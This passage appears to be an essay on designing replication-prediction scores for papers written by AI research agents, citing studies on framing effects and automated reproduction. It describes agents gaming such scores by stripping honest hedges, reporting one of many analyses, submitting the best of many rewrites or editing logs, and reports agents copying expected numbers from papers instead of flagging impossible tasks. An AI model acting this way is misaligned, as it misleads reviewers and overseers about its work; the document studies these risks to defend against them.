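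Excluding wording therefore doesn't make a score safe. It still makes sense to treat evidence differently from wording, because other people can check evidence. They can rerun the code to see whether it produces the reported p-value, but they can't calculate whether an author should have written "suggests" or "shows".

### Hedges and stated probabilities

Hedges can convey true information, such as that a result depends on one unusual sample. They can stay in the paper without affecting the score, because the predictor can take a separate version without them as input.

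Excluding wording from the score may also protect honest hedges, because an agent would then have no reason to remove them. When Li and colleagues had models present a paper's claims and novelty more cautiously, reviewers' ratings fell by an average of 0.35 points, while more assertive versions gained 0.19. An agent rewarded by such reviewers would learn to remove caution, including caution that readers need.

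The agent can also state the probability that its claim will replicate, which the Brier score later compares with the outcome. Suppose the agent's best estimate is 0.65. Reporting 0.65 gives an expected Brier score of 0.65 × 0.35² + 0.35 × 0.65² ≈ 0.23. Exaggerating to 0.90 worsens the expected score to 0.29. Reporting the actual estimate always gives the best expected score.

Replications are slow, so a developer could test a random sample of claims without telling the agent which ones. The predictor shouldn't take the stated probability as an input, because the agent could raise its score by typing 0.95. The Brier score shouldn't be the agent's only reward either, because an agent could score very well by claiming only what everyone already knows, such as that people who sleep less feel more tired.

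### Telling a model to ignore style

The simplest way to exclude wording would be to give a language model the whole paper and tell it to ignore the style. Li and colleagues tried something close to this: they used a strict prompt telling reviewers not to reward presentation unless it changed the scientific assessment.

The table shows the average change in rating from the original paper for three kinds of framing. Evidence framing is how much the text emphasizes favourable comparisons in the results, novelty framing is how assertively it presents its claims, and scope framing is how broadly it states them.

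| Framing | Standard prompt, favourable / unfavourable | Strict prompt, favourable / unfavourable |
|---|---|---|
| Evidence | +0.20 / −0.26 | +0.38 / −0.34 |
| Novelty | +0.13 / −0.34 | +0.24 / −0.37 |
| Scope | +0.15 / −0.27 | +0.12 / −0.31 |

The strict prompt lowered ratings by an average of 1.36 points, but it didn't reduce the gap between favourable and unfavourable versions. For evidence framing, the gap grew from 0.46 to 0.72 points. The strict prompt also required concrete evidence for high ratings, which may have made reviewers more sensitive to how prominently a paper displayed its evidence. These results give no reason to expect that telling a model to ignore style would work, though they aren't a pure test of that instruction.

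Macharla Vasu and colleagues also found in preliminary tests that using different reviewer prompts didn't change the direction or significance of their results. But instructions can strengthen a preference. GPT-5.5 favoured native-style papers over non-native-style ones 1.3 times as often as the reverse, and 6.8 times as often when the researchers told it to give substantial weight to linguistic style.

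### A fixed form

A more reliable way to exclude wording is to give the predictor only a form with fixed entries instead of the prose. The form for the earlier experiment on kindness and charity might look like this, with a few invented details.

| Entry | Content |
|---|---|
| Claim | Recalling a kindness increases donations to charity |
| Design | Experiment, random assignment to two groups |
| Type of effect | Main effect |
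| Sample | 60 adults per group |
| Outcome | Dollars given to charity |
| Statistics | t(118) = 2.85, p = .005, d = 0.52 |

The hedged and boosted reports of this experiment produce the same form, because the form has no field for wording such as "may increase" or "clearly demonstrates". A predictor that always gives the same answer to the same input must therefore score the two reports equally.

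*Automated reproducibility assessments in the social and behavioral sciences* (Holtdirk, Marcolongo and colleagues, 2026) already describes a procedure for writing the claim entry. Trained social scientists restated published claims in plain language. Each statement had to make sense on its own, describe one relationship with a clear direction, and correspond to a hypothesis test in the original paper. Language models then tested the claims and returned the results in fixed fields, including the test statistic, sample size and p-value.

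The choice of which results to report can still frame a claim. Suppose the agent measured donations, volunteering and willingness to sign a petition, and tried four rules for excluding participants. That makes 12 analyses, but the form includes only the one that gave p = .005. A strict correction for 12 tests would raise the p-value to about .06. This may overcorrect, since the analyses overlap, but a predictor given only the form can't make any correction.

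The claim entry can also frame the same result broadly or narrowly. "Recalling a kindness increases generosity" sounds more important than "recalling a kindness increases donations in one online task", although the same data support both. The broader version might lead a replication team to run a different test.

This kind of framing may affect ratings more than vocabulary does. When Li and colleagues made the language simpler or more sophisticated, average ratings barely changed. Evidence framing had the largest effect, and it involved changes in emphasis that could extend to captions and tables. If an agent could choose which results went into the form, it would keep some of its most effective ways to influence the score.

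The form should therefore also include how many outcomes the agent measured, how many analyses it ran and how many participants it excluded. The agent should submit the claim and planned test before it sees the data. A program can then fill in the numbers from the data and logs, so the agent doesn't choose which ones appear.

### Other ways to limit the effect of wording

Some papers don't fit a form well, such as those whose argument depends on several connected studies. The main alternatives keep more of the text but are easier to game.

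| Method | What it reduces | What can still affect the score |
|---|---|---|
| Neutral restatement by another model | The author's own phrasing | Emphasis, omissions and the second model's mistakes |
| Average score over several rewrites | Random differences between versions | Any slant that all versions share |
| Training for equal scores across rewrites | Sensitivity to the kinds of rewriting used in training | Other kinds of rewriting |
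| Wording only for papers from before language models | Authors' opportunity to respond to the score | Older differences in style between fields and periods |

A second model can restate a paper in neutral language before the predictor scores it. Rewriting tends to make papers more alike. In *Stop Automating Peer Review Without Rigorous Evaluation*, it raised the average similarity between papers' abstracts and introductions by 6.5%, although its purpose was to raise scores, not to make the wording neutral. But a restatement still depends on which facts the author chose to include, and the model can add mistakes. Belem and colleagues found that models can also change a claim's certainty even when told not to.

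Averaging scores over many rewrites reduces random variation but not a slant the rewrites share. Suppose a paper starts one standard deviation more confident than neutral, and each rewrite keeps half of that extra confidence and adds random variation of 0.4. Averaging 16 rewrites shrinks the random part to 0.1, but the slant stays at 0.5 no matter how many more the scorer adds.

A developer can also train the predictor to give similar scores to different versions of a paper. If f(x) is the score for the original, f(x′) the score for a rewrite and y the replication outcome, the training could minimize

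(f(x) − y)² + λ(f(x) − f(x′))²,

where a larger λ puts more weight on equal scores. This works only as well as the rewrites used in training. If they cover hedges but not the order of the results, an agent may learn to change the order. And if some of them accidentally change the evidence, the predictor learns to ignore evidence too.

Using wording only for older papers is the safest way to keep the small gain in accuracy, because authors who published in 2012 can't change their papers in response to a score. A funder could use a predictor that includes wording to choose which old claims to replicate first, and switch to the fixed form for new claims.

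### The rewrite-stability test

Researchers can compare all these methods by measuring how much a study's score changes when its paper is reworded. They would take studies with known replication outcomes and produce several versions of each paper, some more confident and some more cautious, with the results unchanged. They would then run every version through the whole process, including any step in which a model fills in the form or restates the text.

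Suppose the confident versions score an average of 0.06 higher than the cautious ones, and scores across studies have a standard deviation of 0.12. The wording then moves the score by half a standard deviation. That is about four times the shift that cancels the benefit of using wording in the worked example, if only the failing claims gain it. (The earlier break-even of 0.23 standard deviations in the wording part equals about 0.12 in the whole score.)

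The researchers also need to score the unchanged papers several times, because a model can give the same text different scores. Li and colleagues found that rewriting tended to raise the scores of papers with low initial ratings and lower the scores of those with high ones. Human reviewers' ratings of the papers showed no such pattern. Some of the pattern may be regression to the mean, in which an unusually low score is likely to be followed by a higher one even if nothing has changed. Scoring the original papers repeatedly would show how much of the pattern this explains.

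A predictor's scores might hardly change when GPT-5.5 rewrites the text but still change when Claude Opus 4.8 does, given how much the two models' effects differed in the experiment by Li and colleagues. An agent can also write many versions and submit the highest-scoring one. If scores for one study vary across versions with a standard deviation of 0.03, the highest of 20 scores will be about 0.056 above the average. The test should therefore report the highest score as well as the average.

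A predictor that always output 0.5 would pass the test. The researchers should therefore also change the evidence, for example by raising the sample size from 120 to 1,200 at the same effect size, and check that the score changes. They should then compare the scores with the known replication outcomes, because a stable score can still be wrong.

### Checking the numbers

Excluding wording makes a predictor depend more on the reported numbers, so someone has to check them, most directly by running the study's code on its data. *AI-Assisted Teams Outperform AI-Led Teams but Not Human-Only Teams* (Brodeur, Valenta and colleagues, 2026) reports that reproducing a study costs about $365 on average at ten leading economics journals.

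Brodeur and colleagues randomly assigned 288 researchers to 103 teams. Some teams worked without AI, some used ChatGPT as an assistant, and the rest had to let ChatGPT lead and could not read the article, data or code themselves. Each team had seven hours to reproduce selected results from a published social science study and look for errors in the code and data.

| | Human-only | AI-assisted | AI-led |
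|---|---|---|---|
| Teams | 33 | 35 | 35 |
| Reproduced the results | 94% | 91% | 37% |
| Major errors found per team | 1.70 | 0.74 | 0.23 |
| Minor errors found per team | 1.00 | 1.40 | 0.69 |

The AI-led result is out of date because the teams used 2024 models, and the researchers call it a lower bound. *AI Coding Agents Can Reproduce Social Science Findings* (Alizadeh, Mosleh and colleagues, 2026) tested newer agents on 54 papers. Claude Code reproduced every selected result for 78% of the papers, and Codex did so for 36%. Alizadeh and colleagues had selected results that people could reproduce from the available materials, apart from ten tasks with missing data or code, so the success rate on ordinary papers would probably be lower.

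Running the code isn't enough to find errors in it. If the code drops the wrong participants, rerunning it produces the same wrong number. The difference in how many major errors human-only and AI-assisted teams found may therefore matter more than their similar success at reproducing results. It's unclear whether that difference would persist with current models.

Another check is to reanalyse the data without the original code. Holtdirk and colleagues gave Claude Opus 4.7 the claim, paper and data for 180 studies from SCORE, and had it write its own analysis five times for each. It produced a usable effect size for 169 of the studies. For 82 studies, they could also compare its results with those of human analysts.

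| | Model, 169 studies | Model, 82 studies | Human analysts, same 82 studies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same conclusion as the original | 80% | 95% | 83% |
| Effect size within 0.05 of the original | 24% | 40% | 28% |
| Effect size within 0.20 of the original | 50% | 65% | 66% |

The effect sizes are in standard deviations, as in the charity experiment. The model usually reached the original conclusion but often got a different number, so a different number alone is weak evidence of an error. The model agreed with the original conclusions more often than the human analysts did, but this doesn't prove that it was more accurate, because the analysts were free to choose other defensible methods. The model may also have seen some of these studies in training, though the researchers found no sign of direct copying.

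A checker may not need most of the paper's prose either. Holtdirk and colleagues found that 22% of the model's effect sizes were within 0.05 of the original when it had only the abstract, compared with 24% when it had the full paper. The claim and the data seem to have been enough to determine most of the analysis.

Access to the paper can even make an AI agent worse at recognizing that a task is impossible. Alizadeh and colleagues included ten tasks that nobody could complete because data or code were missing. Claude Code recognized this every time when it had only the replication materials, but in 63% of attempts when it also had the paper. In many of the other attempts, it took the expected number from the text. Adding a prompt that encouraged agreement with the published results gave a similar rate of 70%, so the paper itself may have caused most of the harm for Claude Code. For Codex,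 the rate fell from 90% with the paper to 60% with the added prompt. These percentages come from only ten tasks, each run three times.

Neither kind of check will necessarily reveal that an agent ran 12 analyses and reported one, because that requires the logs. Luo and colleagues asked a language model to look for four kinds of flaw, including selective reporting, in papers by the two AI systems. Half of the examples contained the flaw being tested for, and the researchers had inserted some of these flaws themselves. The model was right 51% of the time with only the paper and 74% when it also had the logs and code. For selective reporting, its accuracy rose from 54% to 70%.

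Even with the logs, it wrongly flagged 30% of the clean examples. If one paper in five had a flaw, about 60% of the flagged papers would be clean, so a flag should lead to a closer look rather than a penalty. The logs also have to come from a system the agent can't edit, or the agent could leave the 11 failed analyses out of them too.

Cost is less of an obstacle than it used to be. Holtdirk and colleagues limited each run to $5, or $25 for all five, compared with the $365 that journals spend. But they warn that authors might start optimizing their papers to pass automated checks, and that the same tools make it easier to search many analyses for a desired result.

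Reproducing a result doesn't show that it replicates, because a chance result can survive any reanalysis of the same data. Holtdirk and colleagues had only data from a later replication for some of the 180 studies, and the model recovered the original effect less often in those than in studies with the original data. Verified numbers give a predictor better inputs, but checking its predictions still requires collecting new data. Agents may eventually help with that too. *ReplicatorBench* (2026) tests them on 39 social and behavioural science cases, where they must attempt a replication without being given the new data.
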